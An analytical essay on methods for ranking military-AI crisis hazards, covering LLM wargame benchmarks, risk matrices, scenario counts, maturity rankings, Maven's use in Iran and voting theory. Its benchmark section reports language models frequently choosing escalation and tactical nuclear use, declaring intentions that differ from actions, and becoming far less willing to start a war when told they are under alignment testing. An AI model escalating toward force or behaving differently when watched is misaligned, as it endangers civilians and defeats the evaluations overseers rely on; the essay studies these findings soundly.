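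Researchers have since run much larger tests. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a team from CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote 400 scenarios, 100 of them about escalation. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void, and the model must choose between accepting the border and sending troops into the disputed area. The team put different countries into the roles to turn the scenarios into 66,473 questions, which it gave to seven models available in 2024. Qwen2, a Chinese model, chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, according to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. Qwen2 and two American models recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom in more than half of the two-option escalation questions, but no model did so for China, India or Russia.

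These rates depended partly on which options the models were given. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force when the only alternative was restraint, but mostly chose a threat of force once the team added that as a middle option. With all three options available, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 differed by 26 percentage points in how often they chose force. Many of the 66,473 data points repeat a scenario with a different pair of countries, in some cases more than 1,500 times, so the team averaged the results by scenario.

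In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When a player took a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

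GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with, but the pattern matters for ranking because many military AI systems shorten the time available for decisions.

Payne also included a rule that resembles Sisson's technical failures. With a small probability, the game replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less aggressive action and the accident rule replaced it. This illustrates how a malfunction can look like an attack. But Payne decided how often accidents would happen, so the games can't be used to estimate how often real systems fail.

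A simpler design tests which facts make a model more willing to start a war. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) told six models that they led a country considering an invasion, and asked how willing they were to order it on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied seven facts, such as the probability of victory and the expected civilian casualties, setting each to high or low. This gave 128 versions of the scenario, and each model scored every version ten times. Average scores ranged from 2.8 for GPT-5 to 39.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. When Chupilkin added one sentence saying that the invasion was meant to prevent mass atrocities, GPT-5's average rose to 19.8.

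### Why these percentages are not crisis probabilities

Neither a score of 20 on Chupilkin's scale nor Payne's 95% is the probability of a real war, though Payne's figure is easier to mistake for one. A simulation can at most give the frequency of an outcome under its starting conditions. To get the probability of a real nuclear crisis, a government would have to multiply that frequency by the probability that the starting conditions occur, then add up the results for every way a crisis could begin. Nobody knows how likely those starting conditions are. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial, and they all begin with two nuclear powers already in confrontation.

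There is also no correct sample of crises to test. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) observes that there is no well-defined population of prompts to sample from. An average across scenarios therefore depends on which scenarios the researchers happened to write.

It also depends on what they count. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 9,514 prompts about nuclear policy five times each, and every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. CSIS's own preview of the research, published before the Beijing summit in May 2026, put the figure for DeepSeek above 10%. Counting answers rather than whole games could explain part of the difference from Payne's result. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance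 of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The remaining gap presumably comes from differences in the models, the options and the pressure of an opponent who strikes back.

The answers are unstable even when the question stays the same. In the nuclear benchmark, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Small additions to the prompt can change the answers just as much. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had 20 models judge 32 versions of a decision to start a war, with and without a sentence telling them that this was a test of their alignment with human values. The sentence lowered average willingness to start the war from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell in all 20 models. A government that used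 such tests to estimate the risk from its own decision-support system might be measuring only how the system behaves in tests.

Payne's simulations also have models make decisions that governments say people will make. People sometimes make concessions, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, but Payne's models never did. Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China scenario. The nuclear benchmark has no human answers for comparison, partly because experts can disagree so sharply that the team would have needed to consult a wide range of them.

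Games with human players avoid that problem, but they are small. In 2023 CSIS randomly divided 29 people, each with at least ten years of national security experience, into two groups facing the same crisis, and gave only one group an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities. The groups' first responses showed no statistically significant difference, but with so few players, only a large difference would have been detectable. The organisers also scripted the rival to escalate in every round. This was useful for testing the players, but it meant the game could not show how often a rival would escalate.

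Simulations are better at showing what makes escalation more likely than at showing how likely it is. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, four models differed widely in how often they went to war, but adding more rival powers raised the rate of war for all of them, by 5 to 30 percentage points. Such a finding could help governments decide which conditions to investigate, but they would still need evidence from people and real systems before using it to rank a hazard higher.

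### Error logs

To collect the missing data, Sun proposed a detailed log that sorts failures by nature and impact. For errors that nobody can explain, he suggested regular reports on decisions that differed significantly from what a system's operators expected, such as a drone misidentifying a target or a missile defence failing to recognise a threat. This is a sensible way to handle black-box systems, because operators can record that something went wrong without knowing why.

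To be useful for ranking, a log would need to include successes as well as errors. Twelve wrong ship labels in a year might be alarming or trivial, depending on how many ships the software labelled. If it labelled 40,000, the error rate is three in 10,000. The log should also record which version of the software was running and whether an officer caught the error, so that analysts can fill in two steps of the fault tree separately.

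The rate of serious failures would remain hard to estimate for years. If officers caught 11 of the 12 errors, the best estimate is that one dangerous error gets through in every 40,000 uses. But with only one case, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 7,000 to one in 1.6 million. Two militaries could narrow this range sooner by combining their counts, and Kahl's proposed joint classification of failures would help them do so, although states have reasons not to share such records.

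Governments would also learn much more from a log about some hazards than about others. They could eventually use it to calculate error rates for faulty models and distorted signals, but it would contain little evidence of whether a rival intends to destroy a radar station or what the harmed state would do next. Governments that relied on logged data to rank the hazards would therefore still be guessing about attacks, even with good figures for accidents.

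### Comparing different kinds of harm

Seriousness can also be hard to measure. People can count the dead after a strike, but Sisson's list of effects goes well beyond deaths. Suppose one hazard is a mistaken drone strike that kills nine sailors, and another is a cyberattack that blinds an early-warning satellite and kills nobody. A government that counts deaths will rank the strike higher, but a defence ministry may well rank the cyberattack higher because an enemy could then attack with less warning.

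The governments would need to decide how many deaths are as bad as the loss of a satellite before they could put both on one scale. Economists routinely put prices on equipment and on reductions in the risk of death. There is no comparable price for weakened deterrence, which does damage only if it leads someone to attack who would otherwise have held back. Measuring that damage therefore requires the probability of an attack, and figures of that sort are missing.

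Lost military capability is also hard to rank because one side's loss can be the other's gain. Both governments can agree that civilian deaths are harmful, but if Country B loses its coastal radar, Country A may privately count that as a benefit. Adding the two views together would not produce a shared measure of harm. The governments could get a common unit by counting only harm to civilians, which was Sisson's main concern, but the ranking would then leave out what their militaries care about most.

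The seriousness of an initiator also depends on the response. If the strike on the survey ship kills nine people and has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a war that kills 100,000, its expected death toll is 109. If the chance of war is one in 100,000, the expected toll is ten. The strike is the same in both cases, so governments cannot fill in the seriousness column of the ranking before they estimate the probabilities.

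Chupilkin's technique might at least show where the two sides differ. It comes from marketing, where researchers use it to measure how much buyers value each feature of a product. Officials from both countries could score invented incidents that vary in deaths, lost equipment and environmental damage, and analysts could then calculate how much weight each group gives to each harm. Language models would be poor substitutes for the officials. In *The Prompt War*, a high probability of victory raised the average score by 12.6 points while high foreign civilian casualties lowered it by only 5.8, weights that neither government would have chosen.

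Even with a common unit, not everyone will accept multiplying probability by seriousness. This method treats ten certain deaths as equal to a one-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths, and a government may reasonably want to give the larger disaster extra weight. Sisson worries that AI-powered military capabilities could threaten human survival, and a hazard that extreme is hard to rank for a different reason. If eight billion people could die, a one-in-a-billion chance equals eight expected deaths and a one-in-a-million chance equals 8,000. The hazard's rank would depend on which probability was used, and no expert panel can reliably tell the two apart.

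### When a risk matrix reverses the order

Organisations without good numbers often use a risk matrix, a grid that sorts probability and seriousness into bands such as low, medium and high. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such grids can rate the smaller of two risks higher. This matters for two governments that can agree on rough categories but not on figures, because a matrix would otherwise seem well suited to them.

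Suppose a hazard scores 1 for probability if its chance of happening over ten years is under 10%, 2 if it is 10% to 50%, and 3 if it is higher. For seriousness, it scores 1 if it would kill fewer than 100 people, 2 for 100 to 1,000, and 3 for more than 1,000. Its rating is the product of the two scores. The hazards and figures in this example are invented.

| Hazard | Probability over ten years | Deaths if it happens | Matrix rating | Expected deaths |
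|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken drone strike on a ferry | 12% | 150 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 18 |
| Cyber tool that spreads to hospitals | 45% | 900 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 405 |
| False missile warning | 8% | 50,000 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 4,000 |

The matrix ranks the false missile warning last, although its risk is more than 200 times that of the drone strike. It also rates the drone strike and the cyber tool equally, although one is over 20 times worse than the other. These errors arise because each band covers a wide range of values, and because a seriousness score of 3 counts as only three times a score of 1, however many people die.

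Cox found that matrices can do worse than random choice when the likelier hazards are the less serious ones. Military AI hazards probably follow that pattern, with many small malfunctions and very few that could start a war. Narrower bands would help. If each band covered a factor of ten and the governments added the scores instead of multiplying them, two hazards with the same total could differ in risk by at most a factor of 100. But experts would still have to assign each hazard to a band, and those who can't tell a probability of one in ten from one in 10,000 may choose "medium" by default.

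Keeping the ranges and ranking only hazards whose ranges do not overlap would be more honest. If a false missile warning causes between 1 and 10,000 expected deaths a year and a mislabelled ship between 0.1 and 0.9, the warning ranks first wherever the true figures lie within those ranges. A cyber hazard with a range of 0.5 to 50 overlaps with both, so the governments could not rank it above or below either one. They might agree on a few hazards at the top and bottom this way, but they would need another rule for those in the middle.

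## Ranking by number of scenarios and by maturity

Sisson offers two methods for governments that cannot estimate probabilities. One ranks each type of military AI system by the number of foreseeable scenarios in which it could lead to a crisis. The other ranks capabilities by maturity, or how close each is to being ready for military use.

### Counting scenarios

To count scenarios, analysts take a category of system, such as surveillance or command and control, and list every scenario they can foresee in which its failure or use leads to a crisis. They do the same for the other categories and compare the totals. If they find 20 scenarios for command and control and 10 for cyber tools, command and control ranks first.

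The method makes sense if all the paths are about equally likely and equally harmful, because a category with twice as many paths would then be twice as dangerous. The count is also useful because a single rule is unlikely to block many separate paths. Sun, in his reply to Sisson, values scenarios because they direct attention to particular settings. He suggests that states could focus prevention and joint exercises on unintended escalation along land borders or in contested waters.

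A hazard's rank by number of scenarios depends on how finely the analysts divide the scenarios. Suppose one analyst lists a mislabelled civilian ship in five settings (a fishing ground, a strait, a harbour entrance, a storm and a night patrol) and lists a false missile warning once. The mislabelled ship outranks the false warning by five to one, although the false warning could start a nuclear war. Another analyst lists the ship once but lists false warnings separately for satellites, ground radars and ship-borne radars. The false warning now leads by three to one, even though neither analyst has learned anything new about either hazard.

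Ranking by risk avoids this problem. A scenario with probability p and harm s contributes ps to the total. If an analyst splits it into five equally likely versions, only one of which can happen, the scenario count rises from one to five, but each version contributes ps/5, so the total is still ps.

The same problem affects published scenarios. Cohen describes nine ways the first international AI crisis might start, with four listed under autonomous weapons, three under nuclear forces and two under cyberattacks. In the fourth weapons scenario, a state replaces its troops abroad with autonomous weapons, and a crisis might follow in three ways. Allies may doubt the state's commitment and rearm, the state may use force more readily because fewer of its soldiers are in danger, or it may carry out more small operations that provoke others. A single cyber scenario covers attacks on electricity,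 water and hospitals. One nuclear scenario involves autonomous weapons that guard nuclear sites, so it could equally be listed under autonomous weapons.

| How an analyst divides Cohen's scenarios | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear forces | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Cohen's own headings | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Three scenarios for the replacement of troops | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Separate scenarios for electricity, water and hospitals | 4 | 3 | 4 |
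| Weapons that guard nuclear sites go under weapons | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Autonomous weapons come first or joint first in every row, so that result is fairly robust. Cyberattacks, though, move from last place to joint first. Cohen didn't intend her list to be counted, and a count would ignore the evidence of scholars she mentions who argue that cyber operations have proved less escalatory than early theorists expected.

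Other researchers use different categories. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) sorts the pathways from military AI to conflict into five groups, none of which is specifically nuclear or cyber. Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* identifies four pathways by which military AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) distinguishes AI in nuclear command and control, AI in the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, and AI in non-nuclear systems. One of its examples is an AI-aided cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons. Cohen would count this under cyberattacks and SIPRI under non-nuclear systems, while CNAS might put it under command, control and communications.

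Two governments could agree on the divisions in advance, for instance by allowing each category of system one scenario for each of Sisson's seven initiators, however many settings the analysts can think of. That would stop anyone from inflating a total. But a reasonably imaginative analyst can think of a crisis for nearly every initiator, so most categories would score six or seven out of a possible seven, and the count would hardly separate them.

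In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine nine pathways by which smaller wars could make great-power war, catastrophic terrorism or a loss of control over AI more likely or more harmful. Five factors recurred across several pathways, including shorter decision times and the spread of AI capabilities to more actors. They gave these factors priority because a measure that improves one of them would affect several pathways at once. Looking for shared factors is probably a better use of scenarios than counting them by type of system, because it points towards a measure. The result still depends on how the researchers divided the pathways, and they warn that they may be counting some risks more than once where pathways have a common driver.

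### Scenarios that nobody lists

A scenario that nobody foresees is not counted. Sisson accepts this and calls the resulting weights incomplete approximations. The ranking might still be right if every category were missing the same share of its scenarios, but that is unlikely, because a count of published scenarios would partly reflect which subjects researchers study. Kempkey and colleagues point out that research on advanced AI and war has focused almost exclusively on great powers. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, observes that discussions of new technology often centre on nuclear command and control.

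An analyst who listed only confrontations between nuclear-armed states would have left out Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Ukraine used 117 drones, trained with AI and costing at most a few thousand dollars each. By one estimate that Wan cites, 10 to 13 of the bombers they disabled could carry nuclear weapons. Russia had to judge whether Western governments had helped and whether Ukraine had meant to weaken Russia's nuclear forces.

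Adding a line for "other scenarios" would not fully make up for the scenarios a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people to judge diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. People's judgments changed little when the researchers left causes out, and they considered a cause more important when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that when a branch is removed from such a diagram, people do not transfer its full probability to the branch for all other causes. Cars are much more familiar than AI-powered military crises, so a panel that weighs a list of crisis scenarios will probably make the same mistakes. The way the writers divided the list would still affect the ranking, even if experts judged the list instead of counting its entries.

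Governments can still find scenarios useful without counting them. Wan recommends that states map escalation scenarios together and tell each other which activities they find especially escalatory. SIPRI organised a two-day workshop in Stockholm around three scenarios, with participants from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. Three scenarios are far too few for a ranking, but each lets people from rival states disagree about a specific case.

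### Ranking by maturity

A maturity ranking starts with a list of capabilities. Analysts judge how near each one is to military service, and governments address the nearest first. Part of this judgement can be made with technology readiness levels, an engineering scale that NASA devised in the 1970s and the US defence department later adopted. At level 1, scientists have observed a basic principle. At level 4, components work together in a laboratory, and at level 6, a prototype works in a realistic setting. At level 9, the system has worked successfully in actual operations.

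Sisson wants to rank by time, which the levels do not measure. A new aircraft might take ten years to get from level 6 to level 9, while a software update might take months, so a capability at level 5 can enter service before one at level 7. Analysts therefore also have to forecast the pace of development, and Sisson acknowledges that they would need to keep revising their forecasts. A level also applies only to a particular use. A ship-recognition model that has proved reliable in the Persian Gulf may be little more than a prototype in the South China Sea, where the ships and the weather differ.

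Sun calls this method "perhaps the most operational" of the three. When a system is close to service, engineers can test it, and negotiators can ask who will operate it and under what procedures. If it were only a research idea, they would have to invent the answers. There is also little time to act before a system close to service is deployed and commanders begin to rely on it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts nuclear weapons, which evolved over decades, with AI, which may have advanced by the time diplomats finish negotiating.

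But slow negotiations are also a reason not to start with the nearest capability. Suppose one capability is a year from service and another is four years away, and governments negotiate rules for one at a time, taking three years for each. If they start with the nearer capability, they finish both sets of rules two years after the systems enter service. If they start with the more distant one, they finish its rules a year early, but the nearer capability spends five years in service without rules. The better order depends on how much less effective a rule is when it comes late. A ban would be much less effective, whereas a reporting procedure might work nearly as well after the system has entered service.

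Some technologies also arrive much sooner than forecasters expect. Sun warns that ranking by maturity could mean ignoring "immature" technologies that suddenly jump into use. Perry World House reports that the AI-assisted drone coordination in Ukraine's airfield raid went from prototype to battlefield within a single campaign. In 2021, a maturity ranking would probably have placed language models well below image recognition, but ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by February 2026 US forces were using Anthropic's Claude to help rank targets in Iran. The Belfer Center (2025) describes such models as general-purpose systems that users can customise for many tasks, including military ones. This makes sudden jumps more likely, because companies can do most of the development for civilian customers before a military shows any interest.

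A government may also put a system into service before it is ready. In one of Cohen's scenarios, a state deploys autonomous weapons early because rivals may fear them whether or not they work. Her example is autonomous submarines in the South China Sea, where an error could cause a crisis. A ranking based only on readiness levels would put these submarines near the bottom because they are immature, even though their immaturity makes them dangerous. Analysts can avoid this by asking when a government is likely to deploy a system, ready or not, but they then have to predict a political decision.

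### Targeting software in the Iran war

A maturity ranking that flagged capabilities when they reached military exercises would have flagged the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting software, about six years before the 2026 war with Iran. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts search drone footage. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* traces the later system to exercises that began in 2020. By May 2025, more than 20,000 military personnel were using it.

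Even that might have been too late for some civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) investigated early US use of AI targeting in Somalia, well before the Iran war. It found that civilian harm increased when the military introduced AI, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing alone does not show that AI caused the increase, since the military may have changed its strikes in other ways during the same period.

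*AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (The Washington Institute) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran within 38 days. Admiral Cooper of US Central Command said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited it with warning aircrews of Iranian threats in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A commander whose pilots depend on those warnings will not readily give up the software. The strategic benefits are much less clear. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November.

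The dispute over Claude shows that even one component of a system in service is hard to remove. Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to use Claude for fully automated strikes or to track US citizens. The Pentagon objected and moved to end the arrangement, but Claude stayed in Maven while officials looked for a replacement. India TV's *How US military used AI to attack Iran and hit 1,000 targets*, citing the Washington Post, adds that the government might have used its legal powers to keep access if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude. If the Pentagon could not quickly replace a supplier it no longer wanted, a rival state would have little hope of persuading it to give up the whole system.

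International restrictions have made little progress since the war began. At the first UN meeting on military AI, in June 2026, participants considered measures including a binding ban on AI in targeting. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that they reached no consensus, that Russia firmly opposed binding measures and that the United States did not attend. This suggests that systems already in service are hard to restrict, but it is weaker evidence than the Claude dispute because both governments may have had other reasons for acting as they did.

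Changing how forces use a system may be easier than removing it. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, but O'Connor cites media reports that attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told him that such deaths often result from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this type of error. Lewis wanted militaries to check the effects of strikes involving AI and to ask for software features that help prevent civilian harm, both of which they can do with a system already in service.

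A maturity ranking would not help governments decide which of these systems to address first, because Maven, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and India's Akashteer are all in service and so tie for first place. Governments would need a second criterion, such as the severity of the likely harm to civilians, which Sisson allows them to combine with any of her methods.

### Sun's hybrid

Sun proposes governing mature applications first while monitoring emerging ones. For the United States and China, this could mean negotiating rules for targeting software now while a small team follows research on emerging applications such as autonomous submarines. This combination keeps the main advantage of a maturity ranking, that negotiators work on systems they can describe, and gives them some chance of noticing a technology that is about to come into use sooner than expected.

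Sun doesn't specify how many of the available specialists should keep watch or what they should look for. They could use a fixed trigger, such as a capability's first appearance in a large exercise. This would have worked for Maven in 2020, but possibly not for Claude, which was added to an existing system. Negotiators would have to decide whether a new model inside an old system counts as a new capability. Elsewhere in his reply, Sun suggests that states notify each other before deploying AI systems. A notice could also serve as a trigger, though it might arrive only weeks before deployment.

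Triggers designed for civilian AI may be of limited use. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tests them on ten cases. One case, Israel's reported use of Lavender and Gospel to identify targets, was marked "discard" because the proposal excludes military targeting.

Somebody also has to decide when a technology moves up the list. Cohen suggests a public body that would run an "AI Doomsday Clock" with separate dials for autonomous weapons, nuclear forces and cyber weapons. The body would move a technology's dial towards midnight when the technology advanced significantly or a state deployed it somewhere unstable. Cohen concedes that officials might rely less on a body with only public information. Wan points to the scientific advisory boards of existing arms control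 treaties, including the one for chemical weapons, as models for tracking new technology. Such a board could follow commercial language models fairly well from published tests, but it would learn little about a secret submarine programme unless governments briefed it.

Such a board would only advise, and Sun does not say whether both governments would have to accept its advice. If both must agree before a technology moves up the ranking, either can protect its own programme by refusing, but if one can act alone, it may fill the list with its rival's programmes. The governments could let either side move a technology up for discussion but require both to consent to any rule. The worst result would then be unnecessary meetings, which would take up the time of already scarce specialists.

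## How the choice of method changes the order

Sisson's three methods can rank the same hazards very differently. The table compares three hazards using invented numbers. Seriousness is measured in points that cover every kind of harm, and each probability applies once the system is in service.

| Hazard | Yearly probability | Seriousness | Risk | Scenarios | Years until service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
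| A: false alarm in nuclear early warning | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| B: drone that fires on a ship by mistake | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| C: AI cyber tool that disables a satellite network | 0.02 | 400 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

Ranking the hazards by risk gives the order A, C, B. Ranking them by number of scenarios gives B, C, A, and ranking them by maturity gives C, B, A. Each hazard comes first under one method, so two governments could accept every figure in the table and still want to begin with different negotiations.

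The order by risk is also sensitive to changes in the probability estimates. If a new analysis lowers the yearly probability of the false alarm from 0.001 to 0.0004, its risk drops from 10 to 4 and it falls from first place to last. Estimates for events this rare can easily be wrong by a factor of 100, so two panels working in good faith could put the false alarm at opposite ends of the list.

The risk column also doesn't account for the six years before the early-warning software enters service. A government can correct for this by adding up each hazard's risk over a planning period. Over ten years, the false alarm (A) totals 40 points, from four years at 10 points each, while the drone (B) totals 45 and the cyber tool (C) totals 80, so the order is C, B, A. Over 20 years, the totals are 140, 95 and 160, so the order is C, A, B. The false alarm ranks first only if the planning period is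 longer than 30 years.

Few officials value future outcomes as much as present ones. In *Setting Priorities among Risks*, a talk at Tsinghua University, Fischhoff (2013) listed reasons why people value future outcomes less, including opportunity costs and not expecting to be there when they arrive. A minister with four years in office may discount later harms for both reasons.

### Severity for civilians or something else

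Governments that agree on a method still have to choose a criterion. Under any of the methods, Sisson allows them to give priority to the hazards that would harm civilians most, rank them by another feature regardless of severity, or combine features.

Suppose all the harm from the false alarm and the drone would fall on civilians, but only 50 of the cyber tool's 400 points would, because the rest is lost military capability. The risk to civilians is then 10 for the false alarm, 5 for the drone and 1 for the cyber tool, so ranking by that risk gives the order A, B, C. Ranking by probability alone gives B, C, A. Two delegations could both say they rank by risk and discover only later that only one of them was counting lost satellites.

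The same problem can arise even if they count only deaths. Fischhoff pointed out that "risk of death" can mean the probability of dying early or the expected years of life lost, and that the choice depends on whether one gives more weight to the deaths of young people. Suppose a mistaken strike kills nine sailors who each had 45 years left to live, and a satellite failure cuts off emergency calls and kills 12 patients who each had ten years left. The satellite failure is worse by number of deaths, but the strike is worse by years of life lost, 405 to 120.

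Fischhoff argued that the terms of every analysis embody values that favour some interests, and that a common metric hides those values unless it was adopted through a credible public process. He called a universally accepted risk metric that leads directly to action "a dream".

One simple way to combine features is to use one as a filter. The governments could consider only hazards with at least 75 points of harm to civilians, then rank those by maturity. The drone would come first and the false alarm second. The cyber tool, with 50 points, would drop off the list even though it is the only one of the three already in service. A cut-off is easy to explain, but it makes a hazard just below the line look unimportant.

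### How weights decide a combined score

A weighted score keeps every hazard on the list. Analysts put each measure on a ten-point scale, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. In the example, the risk figures are already on that scale. Analysts can divide the scenario counts by 1.2, so that 12 scenarios score 10, and subtract the years until service from 10 to score maturity. The false alarm then scores 10 for risk, 3.3 for scenarios and 4 for maturity. The drone scores 5, 10 and 9, and the cyber tool scores 8, 7.5 and 10.

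| Weights for risk, scenarios and maturity | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 5.8 | 8.0 | 8.5 | C, B, A |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 8.7 | 5.9 | 8.2 | A, C, B |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 4.8 | 8.8 | 8.1 | B, C, A |

A combined score can put any of the three hazards first, depending on the weights, so governments that adopt one will disagree about the weights instead of the method.

The scale can change the order too. With half the weight on scenarios and a quarter on each of the other measures, the drone leads the cyber tool by 8.5 to 8.25. If the analysts instead use an equally common scale, which gives the lowest hazard on each measure 0 and the highest 10, the cyber tool leads by 7.13 to 7.08 with the same data and weights. A combined score can also count the same information twice, because a hazard that can arise in many ways is often more probable too.

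### Three states with three methods

Suppose three states, X, Y and Z, have to choose the top hazard together. X ranks by risk (false alarm, cyber tool, drone), Y by number of scenarios (drone, cyber tool, false alarm) and Z by maturity (cyber tool, drone, false alarm). If each votes for its first choice, the result is a three-way tie. If they vote on the hazards two at a time, the cyber tool wins, although only Z ranks it first. It beats the false alarm with the votes of Y and Z, and the drone with the votes of X and Z.

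This works because the hazards can be arranged on a line from rare and disastrous to frequent and limited (A, C, B), and each state has a favourite on that line and gives lower priority to hazards further from it on either side. Social choice theorists call such orders single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked orders on the same line, majority votes on pairs always produce a consistent ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates this with three bears who share a pot of porridge. One likes it hot, one cold and one warm, and they settle on warm.

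The result depends on honest voting. State Y wants the drone to come first, and it can stop the cyber tool from winning by reporting B, A, C instead of B, C, A. The false alarm then beats the cyber tool, the cyber tool beats the drone, and the drone beats the false alarm, so no hazard wins. Y could produce this ranking without lying about its method by thinking of six more scenarios for the false alarm, which would raise the count from four to ten.

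### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Honest states can produce a cycle as well. Suppose X ranks by risk to civilians, Y by number of scenarios and Z by risk over 20 years. Using only the figures above, their orders are:

- X: A, B, C
- Y: B, C, A
- Z: C, A, B

X and Z rank the false alarm above the drone, X and Y rank the drone above the cyber tool, and Y and Z rank the cyber tool above the false alarm. Whichever hazard the states put first, a majority would rank another above it.

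The sequence of votes then decides the outcome. If the delegates vote first on the false alarm and the drone, the false alarm wins that vote but loses the next one to the cyber tool. If they start with the drone and the cyber tool, the false alarm is the final winner, and if they start with the false alarm and the cyber tool, the drone is. A chair who knows the three orders can therefore pick the winner by setting the agenda.

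The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule cannot remove every difficulty of this kind. With three or more hazards and at least two states, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever orders the states bring.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- It puts one hazard above another whenever every state does.
- It does not let one state's preferences prevail in every case.
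- It orders any two hazards using only the states' preferences between those two.

The last condition is the least obvious, and many voting rules break it. Under a Borda count, for example, a hazard gets three points from each state that ranks it first, two for second place and one for third. When X, Y and Z ranked the hazards honestly by risk, scenarios and maturity, this count would have given the cyber tool seven points, the drone six and the false alarm five. If Y moves the cyber tool from second place to last, all three tie on six. The cyber tool loses its lead over the drone even though every state still ranks those two in the same order. When critics objected that voters could exploit this, Borda reportedly answered that he had designed his scheme for honest people.

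Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only orders. If states grade each hazard instead, they supply more information, and a rule that uses the grades can meet suitably adapted versions of all five conditions. Suppose the grades are urgent, serious, moderate and low. X grades the false alarm urgent, the drone moderate and the cyber tool low. Y grades the drone urgent, the cyber tool serious and the false alarm low. Z grades the cyber tool urgent, the false alarm moderate and the drone low. These grades match the three orders that produced the cycle, but ranking the hazards by their middle grade puts the cyber tool first, because its middle grade is serious and the others' is moderate.

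Grading works only if the states mean the same thing by each grade. If one government calls a hazard "urgent" at a level of danger that another calls "serious", the extra information is useless and a theorem similar to Arrow's applies again. This would be an obstacle for the United States and China, whose experts have so far written separate glossaries. Weighted scores also avoid Arrow's theorem, because they use amounts as well as orders, but someone must first choose the weights and scales.

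### Agreeing on the dimension of dispute

States can also escape the theorem if their rankings are restricted in some way. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, argued that deliberation can promote the conditions under which a group's choices make sense together. It might do so, for example, by producing the shared dimension that List described.

In the cycle, each hazard comes last in one state's order, so none of them can be the middle option on a line that all three states share. Suppose discussion persuades X to see the question as a choice between rare disasters and frequent accidents, a view that already fits the other two states' orders. X still puts the false alarm first, but it now puts the cyber tool second because that is closer to the false alarm on the line. Its order changes from A, B, C to A, C, B. The cycle disappears, and the cyber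 tool beats both other hazards.

Larger groups may not need everyone to fit a common dimension. List cites studies suggesting that a consistent majority ranking is likely if 75% of people, or even fewer, do. In a group of three states, though, a single exception can cause a cycle, as X did.

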